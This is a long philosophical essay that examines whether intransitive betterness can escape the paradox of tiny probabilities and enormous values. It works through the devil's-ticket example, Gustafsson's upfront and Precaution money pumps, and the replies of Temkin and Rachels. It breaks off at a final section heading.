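# Can intransitivity escape the paradox of tiny probabilities and enormous values? Gustafsson's money pumps and Temkin's spectrum arguments

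## The devil's tickets and the three ways out

Decision theorists and value theorists both study how a small chance of a great benefit compares with a modest benefit that is certain. Nearly everyone who works on this question assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever one option is better than a second, and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third as well. The philosopher Larry Temkin argued at length against taking this for granted in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas gave the dispute new importance in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), where they showed that anyone who keeps transitivity must weigh tiny probabilities of enormous goods in one of two ways, both hard to accept.

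The paradox begins with a dying person who has no afterlife to look forward to. God gives them a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

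Write D0 for God's ticket and Dn for the ticket after n trades.

| Ticket | Years of happy life | Chance that it pays |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1 | certain |
| D1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| D2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| D693 | 10^693 | just under 1 in 2 |
| D2,302 | 10^2,302 | just under 1 in 10 |
| D50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent by itself, because the expected number of years (the years on the ticket multiplied by the chance of getting them) grows almost tenfold. But the whole series turns a certain good into almost certain death, and D50,000 does not look better than D0.

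### Why a theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a general result about prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A payoff is a gain or loss of some good, measured from a fixed baseline, and there is in principle no limit to its size. Most of the prospects they discuss give a payoff x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Every theory that ranks such prospects has at least one of three properties.

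- **Recklessness.** For every finite payoff x and every probability p above zero, some finite payoff y is large enough that a chance p of y beats x for certain.
- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some finite payoff x, and some slight drop from p to q, that no finite payoff can make up for. A chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of y, whatever the size of y.
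- **Non-transitivity.** For some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

A reckless theory ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of years of life above a guaranteed hundred more years. On a timid theory, at some point no number of extra years can make up for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of survival.

The proof starts from a theory that is not timid. For such a theory, there is some standard for which probabilities count as close together, such that a big enough payoff always makes up for a drop to a lower probability that is close by that standard.

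1. Take any sure payoff x0, however good, and any target probability, however tiny.
2. Choose a finite list of probabilities that descends from 1 to the target, with each one close to the next.
3. Since the theory is not timid, there is a payoff x1 such that x1 at the second probability on the list is better than x0 for sure. There is likewise a payoff x2 such that x2 at the third probability is better than x1 at the second, and so on down to the target.
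4. Now apply transitivity. The prospect with x2 beats the one with x1, which beats x0 for sure, so the prospect with x2 beats x0 for sure. The prospect with x3 beats the one with x2, so it beats x0 for sure as well. Repeating the inference down the list shows that a tiny chance of the last payoff beats x0 for sure.

Because x0 and the target could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

Step 2 might seem to hide a gap. A sequence of ever smaller reductions can continue for ever and get nowhere near zero: the numbers 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on keep falling and never reach 1/2. Could the devil's reductions stall above some threshold in the same way? They could if he chose them badly, but nothing forces him to. Beckstead and Thomas assume that the numbers close to any given probability include a small interval on either side of it. Once the sequence has entered the interval around 1/2, one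 slight reduction can take it to exactly 1/2 and another can take it below. In mathematical terms, the range from the target up to 1 is compact, so finitely many such intervals cover it and finitely many steps cross it. (In the deathbed story the problem never comes up, because powers of 0.999 eventually fall below every positive number.)

Someone can stop the devil with a different sort of threshold, by treating every chance below, say, one in 10^30 as no chance at all. But this is timidity, because no payoff can then compensate for a slight drop in probability that crosses the threshold.

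The result also doesn't depend on years of life being the prize. Beckstead (2013), in the dissertation that first set out the paradox, considered the objection that extra years might eventually lose their value because one gets bored. He replied that the same problem arises for any good of which more is better and a lot more is a lot better, such as the flourishing of human civilisation over time. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a mirror image of the trilemma in which the payoffs are years of suffering.

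Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* reaches nearly the same choice with a simpler argument. "Fanaticism" is Wilkinson's word for a view very close to recklessness. The argument begins with saving one stranger's life for certain, then moves to saving 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999, then 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999², and so on. After about 48 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10^21. The argument needs transitivity and one other premise, Minimal Tradeoffs, which says that for some fixed fraction r below 1, a large enough increase in value can always compensate for multiplying the probability of success by r. The fraction can be as close to 1 as one likes. Because it stays the same at every step, enough steps will bring the probability as close to zero as one likes.

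Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up transitivity or Minimal Tradeoffs. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will prefer to give up Minimal Tradeoffs. They might posit a threshold probability, perhaps unknown or vague, such that no value at a probability below it can outweigh any value at a probability above it, or they might put an upper limit on how much an outcome can count. Wilkinson says less about giving up transitivity, remarking that betterness would be "a peculiar thing" without it. A footnote adds that the most compelling arguments against transitivity, including Temkin's, rely on there being several distinct kinds of moral value, while the paper considers only theories with one.

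That reply has some force against an intransitive ranking of the devil's tickets, which all offer the same good. But the tickets differ in the size of the prize and the chance of winning it. Part of the dispute is whether trade-offs between those two can break transitivity, as trade-offs between two values perhaps can.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, calls the problem a "quadrilemma" and recommends an option that Beckstead and Thomas leave out, rejecting formal approaches to such decisions. He regards formal theories of choice as models, which fail outside the range for which people built them. Many enthusiasts for decision theory already admit that their models fail for gambles with infinite expected value.

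In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that formality is irrelevant. Anyone with dispositions that cover all the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not those dispositions come from a formula. Chappell seems right, because the proof needs only a ranking, which can come from gut feeling. Leaving neighbouring tickets unranked doesn't help either. If the later ticket is not better than the earlier one however large its payoff, the ranking meets the definition of timidity. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit in advance to any verdict on so remote a case. That is coherent, but it amounts to declining to rank the tickets, and someone who wants to know how good they are will still have to choose between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity.

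### What the intransitive option amounts to

Someone who takes the intransitive way out agrees with the devil about every single trade. D1 is better than D0, D2 is better than D1, and so on, without exception, up to D50,000. What this person denies is that D50,000 is better than D0. The attraction is plain enough: both of the judgements that made the story puzzling survive, and the only casualty is the principle that set them against each other. (Breaking transitivity somewhere or other is not enough. A theory could be intransitive about something else and still be reckless about the tickets.)

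Every comparison between the tickets can be put in terms of "at least as good as". *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) sets out this construction for outcomes and applies it to preferences as well. One thing is better than another when it is at least as good as the other and the other is not at least as good as it. If the last ticket, D50,000, is not better than the first, D0, there are three possibilities for how the two compare.

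- **A circle.** D0 is at least as good as D50,000, and D50,000 is not at least as good as D0. The first ticket is then better than the last, and following the "better than" relation from ticket to ticket leads back to the start.
- **A tie.** Each is at least as good as the other, so the two are equally good.
- **A gap.** Neither is at least as good as the other. The two tickets are not equally good, and neither is better.

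Beckstead's dissertation mentions only the circle, saying that someone who avoids both recklessness and timidity must rank the options "in a circle". The 2023 paper's wider definition also includes the tie and the gap. A person who ranks D0 and D50,000 as equal, or leaves a gap between them, can violate transitivity without violating Acyclicity, which is Tarsney's name for the principle that rules out circles. Acyclicity is significantly weaker than transitivity. Tarsney considers denying it a very serious drawback, and finds transitivity a considerably more contentious premise.

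All three forms do break it, and a short argument finds the place. Go up the sequence from D1 and stop at the first ticket that is not better than D0. There must be one, since D50,000 is not better than D0. Call it Dk. It cannot be D1, because the devil's opening trade was an improvement. So there is a ticket D(k−1) between D0 and Dk, and three things are true:

- Dk is better than D(k−1), because every trade is an improvement;
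- D(k−1) is better than D0, because Dk is the first ticket that is not;
- Dk is not better than D0.

That is a violation of transitivity involving only three tickets. The argument holds whether D0 is better than Dk, ties with it or stands in a gap with it, so it covers every form of the option. The relation may also change for later tickets. D0 might stand in a gap with Dk and the next few thousand tickets, and then be better than all the rest.

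The triple is harder to accept with numbers in it than intransitivity is in the abstract. Suppose that k is 2,302, where the chance of survival first falls below one in ten. Then a 10.004 per cent chance of 10^2,301 years is better than one sure year, but a 9.994 per cent chance of ten times as many years is not, even though it is the better of the two gambles. A different k would change the figures but not the pattern. The timid theorist has to say that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in payoff. The intransitive theorist never has to say that about neighbouring tickets, but does have to say that somewhere a slight drop, even with a tenfold increase in payoff, turns a ticket that is better than the sure year into one that is not. The exact point may be vague or unknown, as Wilkinson allows for the timid theorist's threshold.

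Beckstead and Thomas discuss this only briefly and leave the full discussion to Temkin and the literature around *Rethinking the Good*. They grant that their arguments could be read as support for non-transitivity, but say they are not inclined to accept it. In their closing remarks, they still call it a fair reaction to become more confident in non-transitivity, since they have raised new difficulties for recklessness and timidity but none for non-transitivity. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, also notes that denying transitivity would block the step to fanaticism, but sets the idea aside to keep the discussion manageable.

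In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox for the Global Priorities Institute, Francis hints at a reason for setting the intransitive option aside: if the deals keep getting better, how could the last one not be better than the first? The question shows how natural transitivity is, but a defender of intransitivity can reply that each ticket is better than the one before because it offers ten times the years for almost no extra risk. That reason doesn't apply when D50,000 is compared with D0, because the extra risk is then nearly total.

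A harder problem appears when someone has to act on the ranking. Every trade counts as an improvement, so a person who accepts each one as it comes will finish with D50,000, exactly as a reckless person would. Disapproving of that last ticket does not by itself prevent this. Money-pump arguments, which Gustafsson (2022) collects and defends in *Money-Pump Arguments*, are therefore relevant here. In them, an agent with intransitive preferences pays for something they could have kept for free.

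An older, similar story ends the same way. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) builds on an argument by Wei Dai and imagines a person with an 80 per cent chance of living 10^(10^10) years. For a penny, a salesman offers to increase the lifespan from L years to 10^L years, but the deal also multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999. The person accepts this offer and many more like it, which are free, until the chance of surviving the next hour is one in 10^1,000. The salesman then sells back the original gamble for another penny, leaving the person two cents poorer with the same 80 per cent chance as before.

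## A circular ranking of the tickets and the upfront money pump

The customer in that story takes each offer without asking what will follow, and so do the victims of the earliest money pumps. In Gustafsson's first example, from 1955, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the more prestigious post pays only a little less. But C pays so much more than A that the professor prefers C to A. The professor therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

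### How foresight stops the standard pump

Losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality, so a convincing money pump has to work on an agent who knows all the offers in advance. The dean's scheme does not work on such an agent if the professor uses backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. Suppose that only the last swap costs anything. At the last offer, the professor would hold B and would pay $20 to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A minus $20, and the professor would rather keep C. So the professor will refuse the second offer, which makes the first a plain swap of A for C. The professor will accept that swap and lose nothing.

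Foresight also protects an agent who is offered the devil's tickets. Suppose an agent thinks the later of any two tickets is better, unless it cuts the chance of survival by more than a factor of ten, in which case the earlier one is better. This ranking is circular because each ticket ranks above the one before it, yet D0 ranks above D50,000. The devil offers D1, D2 and so on up to D50,000, and then offers to sell back D0 for one day of the sure year. An agent who went past D2,301 would continue to D50,000 and then buy back D0, ending up with 364 days. The agent foresees this and prefers D2,301, which gives a 10 per cent chance of 10^2,301 years, so it stops there and the devil gets nothing.

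### The upfront money pump

Rabinowicz (2000) showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent exploiter can money-pump even an agent with foresight. The dean makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the professor refuses, so refusing the first swap no longer guarantees keeping A. A professor who reasons backward accepts all three offers and pays.

But this reasoning assumes that the professor would still choose rationally, and expect to, even after an irrational choice. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that refusing the first offer is already irrational by the standards of the argument, and two offers remain. Someone who has just made one mistake might well expect to make another. If the professor does expect this, refusing the first offer can be the right choice, and the pump fails.

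Dougherty avoids the problem by giving the agent one of each good at the start. Each trade then leaves the agent with a collection they prefer, whatever they do about the other trades. This works only if the agent's preferences stay the same however much of each good they already have, and if one choice does not influence another. The approach suits pints of ice cream, Dougherty's example, better than the devil's tickets, because a dying person with several tickets would hardly value each one as if it were the only one.

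Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a neater solution, which is to ask for the payment first. In the dean's office it would go like this:

1. The professor holds A and may pay $20 to keep it and hear no more offers.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A.
3. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A, and that is the last offer.

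A professor who refused every offer would keep A for free. But at the last offer the professor would take C, which is better than A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. This makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. The professor prefers A minus $20, and so pays the $20 at the start.

This pump needs much less trust in one's future rationality, because the recommended choice is always to accept, and accepting ends the offers. The argument doesn't depend on what the professor would do after an irrational choice. Suppose the professor could reach the last offer without choosing irrationally. They would still be rational there and would take C. But they would have foreseen this when they refused B, and they prefer B to C, so refusing B was irrational after all. Now suppose refusing to pay was rational. The professor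 would then be rational at the second offer and would take B. They would have foreseen this too, and they prefer A minus $20 to B, so refusing to pay was irrational after all.

The same scheme works for a circle of any length. The exploiter asks for a payment, then offers the option ranked just below the agent's own, then the one below that, and so on round the circle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a "ruinous" version that repeats the circle many times and extracts more than a million dollars. It works on an agent who would still prefer the higher-ranked of two neighbouring options if it cost one cent more than the other, however much both cost.

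### The pump applied to the tickets

Gustafsson does not discuss the devil's tickets, but the longer pump applies to them unchanged. The agent holds D0, the sure year. The devil first offers to go away in return for one day of that year. If the agent refuses, the devil offers D50,000 in exchange for D0, then D49,999, and so on down to D1. Accepting any offer ends the series. An agent who refuses all 50,001 offers keeps the whole year.

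| Offer | What accepting gives | What refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 364 days for certain | D50,000 |
| 2nd | D50,000 | D49,999 |
| 3rd | D49,999 | D49,998 |
| 50,000th | D2 | D1 |
| 50,001st | D1 | D0 |

An agent with a circular ranking prefers each ticket to the one numbered just below it, so at the last offer they would accept D1 rather than end up with D0. Refusing D2 would then lead to D1, so they would accept D2, and they would accept D3 for the same reason. This reasoning extends back to the second offer, where they would accept D50,000 because refusing it leads only to D49,999. The first offer is therefore a choice between 364 certain days and less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night. The agent takes the 364 days, giving up a day of the year they already had.

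The fee could be much larger than a day, because it only has to be smaller than the wide margin by which D0 beats D50,000. For example, an agent who would rather have one certain week than D50,000 will give up the rest of the year.

With so many offers, the weaker assumption about trust is important. Someone who had refused D50,000, D49,999 and thousands more would have every reason to doubt their own judgement. The proof never relies on what such a person would do. It relies on six other things:

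- The agent uses backward induction wherever they can arrive without having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Unexploitability.
- Someone who prefers one option to another also prefers some soured version of it, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect they care about and otherwise the same. Here the soured option is the year with a day missing. This premise, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, rules out an agent who escapes simply by never being willing to pay.
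- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point (Decision-Tree Separability).
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have them in any situation. This is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability.
- The series of offers is possible.

Because of the fifth premise, it doesn't matter that nobody will ever meet the devil. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether being exploitable shows that the preferences are irrational. In his later book, Gustafsson uses the second and fifth premises to argue that it does, so a critic who accepts that the preferences are exploitable but denies that they are irrational has to reject one of those premises.

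One might object that paying the fee is sensible, because the agent cannot make their later self turn down D1 and so never really had the option of keeping D0 for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences. His argument is against those preferences, which are the only reason the agent cannot rely on keeping D0.

The sixth premise fails for some circular preferences. Gustafsson discusses a person, first described by John Broome, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The last preference comes from a wish not to be a coward, and staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Nobody could therefore choose "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" over mountaineering, so nobody can offer the trades. Gustafsson responds by describing options in terms of what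 a person may rationally care about, in this case cowardice, and checking whether a circle remains.

The tickets seem to pass. Each one offers some probability of living some number of years. Neither the probability nor the number of years depends on which other tickets the devil has shown, and the same dying person could hold any of the tickets. The lifespans are physically absurd, but anyone who objects to the pump for that reason should also object to the original paradox.

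An agent could still copy the reluctant mountaineer and say that keeping D0 is timid when the alternative is D1 but prudent when it is D50,000. If that difference matters, keeping D0 timidly and keeping it prudently are separate options, and the circle becomes a line with "D0, kept prudently" at the top and "D0, kept timidly" at the bottom. But the agent has then given up intransitivity, and the transitive ranking also puts D50,000 above D1, a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That is hardly less reckless than ranking D50,000 above D0.

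### Self-regulation, resolute choice and infinite series

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended circular preferences by appeal to self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any option that could lead through permitted choices to a result they would not have picked from all the possible results. Nobody would pick 364 days when 365 is available, because 365 days is better than 364 and also better than everything that 364 is better than. So the self-regulating agent refuses to pay the fee.

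Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, since it shows that refusing the fee is irrational for anyone with these preferences who stays rational and expects to stay rational. Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents at least keep their money. They do, but the question is whether their preferences are rational.

Gustafsson also has a pump that self-regulation cannot stop. It can be built from three of the tickets, because the agent who follows the factor-of-ten rule prefers D0 to D2,302, D2,302 to D2,301, and D2,301 to D0. Give this agent a lottery with an equal chance of each of these tickets. They can pay one small fee now to end the offers. If they don't, then after the draw the devil will offer to replace the ticket they have won with the one they prefer to it, for two small fees. They would accept the offer whichever ticket they had won. So if they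 refuse to pay now, they will end up with the same chances of the same three tickets, but they will be two fees poorer. Self-regulation gives no guidance, because the agent would not have picked either result from the full range. Paying one fee is better than paying two, so they pay now.

A more popular escape is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute agent plans to refuse all 50,001 offers, does so, and keeps the year. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of this idea and argues that each fails.

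On one version, the agent follows the plan while still preferring not to. At the last offer they turn down D1, although they prefer it to D0 and nothing further will happen if they take it. Defenders say that the plan has served the agent well, because without it they would have paid the fee. But by the last offer they no longer risk paying the fee, and they are still refusing a ticket they prefer. Someone who rejects Decision-Tree Separability may not be moved by this, but they have to accept the awkward result that the person who agreed with the devil about every trade now refuses the first one from the original story.

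In another version, the agent changes their preferences when they adopt the plan, so that D0 comes to seem better than every other ticket. This stops the pump, but only because the agent's preferences are no longer circular. If a rational agent has to give up certain preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against those preferences. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that was not in the original series of offers. If it were added, it could come with a drawback large enough to make it unattractive. The same is true of making oneself unable to break the plan.

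The agent could instead care about the plan itself, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson argues that it is not rational to care about either for its own sake. Having made a plan an hour ago is no reason to turn down a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. Caring about exploitation looks more reasonable, since the agent has not yet lost anything at the first offer. But once they have refused the fee, nobody can exploit them any more, so they will follow their other preferences and accept D50,000. With these tickets, then, the wish not to be exploited would have to be strong enough to make near-certain death that night better than losing one day. This seems a stronger objection than the general claim that such a wish is irrational, which many people would dispute.

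Some critics reply that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers can make anyone lose money. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering you more money, without end. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth accepting if you simply prefer more money to less, yet accepting them all leaves you with a loss.

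Gustafsson answers with another proof by contradiction. If rationality required you to accept every offer, you would foresee the penalty at the start and refuse the first offer, so rationality cannot require you to accept them all. You will pass up some money wherever you stop, since you could always have stopped later. But passing up a gain doesn't count as exploitation, whereas paying for what you already had does. Gustafsson only sketches what you should do in such a case. This question doesn't arise for the ticket pump, because it ends after 50,001 offers.

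### Must a rational agent prefer what is better?

The argument so far concerns preferences, while the trilemma concerns which prospects are better. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that one ought always to choose the best prospect. A defender of intransitivity can therefore accept the argument and still insist that the ranking of prospects from better to worse is circular, even though a rational person's preferences are not.

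Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels both take roughly this line. According to Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Temkin replies that a money pump threatens only people who keep their intransitive preferences and repeatedly act on them. Someone who always took the better of the options in front of them could be pumped, but they would also never give up smoking or study for an exam. This reply works well against the dean's original scheme, but less well against the upfront pump, whose victim looks ahead and acts only once.

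Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, holds that when X is better than Y, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, a rational person who could have any of the three will not always prefer what is better. Someone who has X may refuse to trade it for Z while knowing that Z is better. If there is some other reason to favour one of the three, they should switch to that one and keep it. If there is none, all the choices are equally wise, and they may as well keep what they have. On this view, the dying person can keep God's ticket and refuse to pay the fee while still believing that D1 is better.

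Handfield objects that Temkin and Rachels owe an account of how someone should choose when betterness is circular. Suppose that someone can freely pick any experience from a series that runs from a month of excruciating torture to many years of a mosquito bite, and that betterness goes in a circle through the whole series, so no option is best. The person might conclude that every choice is as good as any other, pick at random, and end up with the torture. They have paid nobody and chosen only once, so neither defence against the money pump shows what they did wrong.

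Choosing at random among the 50,001 tickets would be just as bad, because it would give the agent about a 2 per cent chance of surviving the night when they could have had a year of life for certain.

Rachels had already suggested, as part of an answer, that there may be a special reason to avoid an option that involves much greater pain than some other option. That would rule out the torture, and a similar principle about near-certain death would rule out D50,000. But this principle would not identify which ticket to choose, and an agent who settles on any ticket below D50,000 turns down the next one up, even though it is available and the agent thinks it is better.

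If betterness need not guide preference, the pump shows only that a rational agent cannot let their preferences follow the circular ranking of the tickets all the way round. It does not refute the ranking itself. Someone who defends the ranking can still agree with the devil about the value of every trade, but needs some other reason to decide which trade to refuse.

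## Rankings without a circle, and the same test for reckless and timid theories

A defender of intransitivity can also hold preferences that don't form a circle. The upfront pump works only on someone who prefers D0 to D50,000, and a defender whose ranking has a tie or a gap between those two tickets doesn't have that preference. Gustafsson argues that rational preferences cannot take either form.

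### A tie between the first ticket and the last

An agent might prefer each ticket to the one before it and be indifferent between D0 and D50,000. In the upfront pump, this agent too works out that refusing the fee of one day means ending up with D50,000. But they like D50,000 just as much as the full year, so they have no reason to give up a day to avoid it. They refuse the fee and take D50,000, which is no loss by their own ranking, although they will almost certainly die that night.

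Gustafsson repairs the pump by making one of the tied options slightly worse. Suppose D50,000 comes with a mild headache this evening, whether or not the ticket pays. The agent prefers D50,000 to D49,999 by some margin, so if the headache is mild enough, they still prefer this soured ticket to D49,999. Since D0 was tied with D50,000, it should beat the soured ticket. That completes a circle: D0 beats the soured ticket, which beats D49,999, and so on down to D1, which beats D0. The devil can then run the upfront pump with the soured ticket in place of D50,000.

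An intransitivist will object to the step from "level with D50,000" to "better than D50,000 with a headache". That step relies on Unidimensional IP-Transitivity, the premise that someone who is indifferent between X and Y prefers X to any soured version of Y that they like less than Y. This is a special case of transitivity, as Gustafsson admits, and there are everyday cases against it. A person might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that indifference that persists after such a change behaves like a gap, and that a different money pump deals with gaps.

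He also has an argument that does not need the premise. Suppose that D2,302 is the first ticket that is not better than D0, and the two tie. The agent then prefers D2,302 to D2,301 and D2,301 to D0, but is indifferent between D0 and D2,302. The argument uses three gambles on a wheel with red, white and blue sectors.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | D2,302 | D2,301 | D0 |
| G2 | D2,301 | D0 | D2,302 |
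| G3 | D0 | D2,302 | D2,301 |

On red and on white, the agent prefers G1's ticket to G2's, and on blue they like the two equally. G2 compares with G3 in the same way, and so does G3 with G1. Under the Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance, a gamble is better than another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event that might happen. So G1 is better than G2, G2 is better than G3, and G3 is better than G1, which means the upfront pump applies to the gambles. A wheel with 50,001 sectors gives the same result for the whole series of tickets, so it doesn't matter where the tie falls.

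Here the intransitivist has to reject eventwise dominance. Gustafsson points out that the usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the trips to Austin and Boston, don't count against this principle. But a more direct reason to doubt it is that, if the three colours are equally likely, every gamble on the wheel gives a one-third chance of each ticket. Someone who cares only about the chances of the outcomes will therefore think the gambles equally good, whatever eventwise dominance implies. This attitude is odd, though, because the person would be glad to have G1 on two colours and no worse off with it on the third, yet wouldn't pay a penny to have it instead of G2.

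### A gap between the first ticket and the last

A small change to one option doesn't settle a gap between two options. In an example from Sartre, someone is torn between caring for their mother and fighting for their country, and a slight drawback to one option would leave them just as torn. Similarly, an agent with a gap between D0 and D50,000 still has one if D50,000 comes with a headache or D0 loses a day, so souring doesn't produce a circle. The wheel doesn't produce one either, because on blue the ticket from G1 is no longer at least as good as the ticket from G2.

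The obvious pump for a gap has two steps. The devil offers D50,000 in exchange for D0, then offers D0 back with a day missing. An agent who considers each offer by itself might accept both, because neither involves taking something they like less. An agent with foresight keeps D0, because the first swap can lead only to D50,000, which they don't prefer to D0, or to 364 days, which is worse.

Gustafsson uses this caution against the agent in the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds D0 and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

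| Offer | What accepting gives | What refusing could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 364 days | 363 days or D50,000 |
| 2nd | 363 days | D50,000 |
| 3rd | D50,000 | D50,000 with a headache, or D0 |
| 4th | D50,000 with a headache | D0 |

The agent has a preferential gap at the fourth offer, so they might accept or refuse it. Refusing the third offer risks the headache, and the only other possible outcome is D0, which they don't prefer to D50,000, so a cautious agent accepts. The second offer is then a choice between 363 days and D50,000, and again they might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving them with 363 days, and the only other possible outcome is D50,000, which they don't prefer to 364 days, so the cautious agent accepts the first offer and gives up a day.

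This pump needs several premises that the pump for circles does not:

- A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson treats this as a stipulation, because otherwise a gap would be no different in practice from a tie.
- If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other.
- It is irrational to pass up X for a choice between Y and a soured X, and then take the soured X.
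- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The last three premises support the caution. Suppose someone swaps D0 for D50,000 and then swaps D50,000 for 364 days. One of these choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because D0 is no longer available and 364 days is no worse than D50,000. So giving up D0 was irrational, and it would have been even if the person had then kept D50,000.

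Gustafsson grants that the argument would be blocked by a rule that agents keep to their plan unless they prefer to leave it. Under this rule, an agent who plans to refuse all four offers would refuse the fourth, because they don't prefer D50,000 with a headache to D0. Foreseeing this, they also refuse the third offer, because they don't prefer D50,000 to D0. They refuse the first two because these are plainly worse than keeping 365 days. So they keep the whole year and, unlike a resolute agent with a circular ranking, never act against a preference.

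Gustafsson replies that abandoning the plan at the fourth offer would not be irrational. When the agent made the plan, the only reason against D50,000 with a headache was that they could have had D50,000 without one. That is no longer possible, and a past decision is not in itself a reason to keep D0. This is a good reply to the claim that rationality requires people to keep their plans, but it works less well against an agent who simply knows that they will keep theirs. Gustafsson maintains that even this agent must take precautions, because his premises don't depend on what the agent expects to do. But someone who is certain to refuse the fourth offer has nothing to guard against at the third, so it seems more reasonable to doubt one of the premises that require the precautions.

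The Precaution Money Pump also does not use the 49,999 tickets in between. It is an argument against all gaps in preferences, including gaps in transitive preferences, so many others besides intransitivists resist it. Tarsney, for example, does not dispute transitivity but is inclined to reject Completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps.

A gap is therefore the intransitivist's best protection against exploitation, but it offers little protection against the devil. In the original upfront pump, an agent with a gap who refused the fee would still accept D50,000, for the same reasons as an agent with a circular ranking. A rule about keeping plans doesn't prevent this, because it lets them leave a plan for something they prefer. So the first offer is a choice between 364 days and D50,000, and the gap allows either. If they take the 364 days, they pay for something they could have kept for free.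 To avoid doing that, they have to take D50,000 and almost certainly die that night.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

The standard reckless and timid theories are both versions of expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a numerical utility and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that the theory is reckless if the utility of finite payoffs has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. Without a limit, some payoff is always good enough to compensate for a tiny chance of getting it. If there is a limit, a payoff's utility can be so close to it that no larger payoff makes up for a slight drop in probability.

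If utility equals the number of years, the agent accepts all 50,000 trades. Suppose instead that t years have a utility of t/(t + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent then accepts five trades and stops at D5, a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. Moving to D6 would multiply the years by ten, but it would raise the utility of the prize by only about 0.09 per cent and cut the chance of getting it by 0.1 per cent. The agent ranks D4,613 and every later ticket below D0.

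The devil cannot pump either agent with these tickets. Gustafsson uses his money pumps to defend four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. If prospects have finitely many outcomes, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four, whether or not their utility has a limit. So the pumps don't favour recklessness over timidity, or the reverse.

A reckless agent can accept Continuity, which implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. The agent can agree that any given finite payoff becomes a bad bet when its probability is low enough, and only adds that some larger payoff would be a good bet at that probability.

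An infinite payoff changes this. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some very long finite life to any sure finite life, and finds the same chance of an endless happy life at least as good as that gamble. Beckstead and Thomas conclude by transitivity that any chance of endless life, however small, is better than any sure finite life, which violates Continuity. An exploiter could then charge this agent a fixed fee to swap D0 for a gamble that gives endless life with some tiny probability and D0 otherwise, and could keep the fee the same however small the probability. Gustafsson calls his argument for Continuity "almost a money-pump argument" because the agent gets something for the fee. He also allows that infinite differences in preference might justify paying it.

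### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

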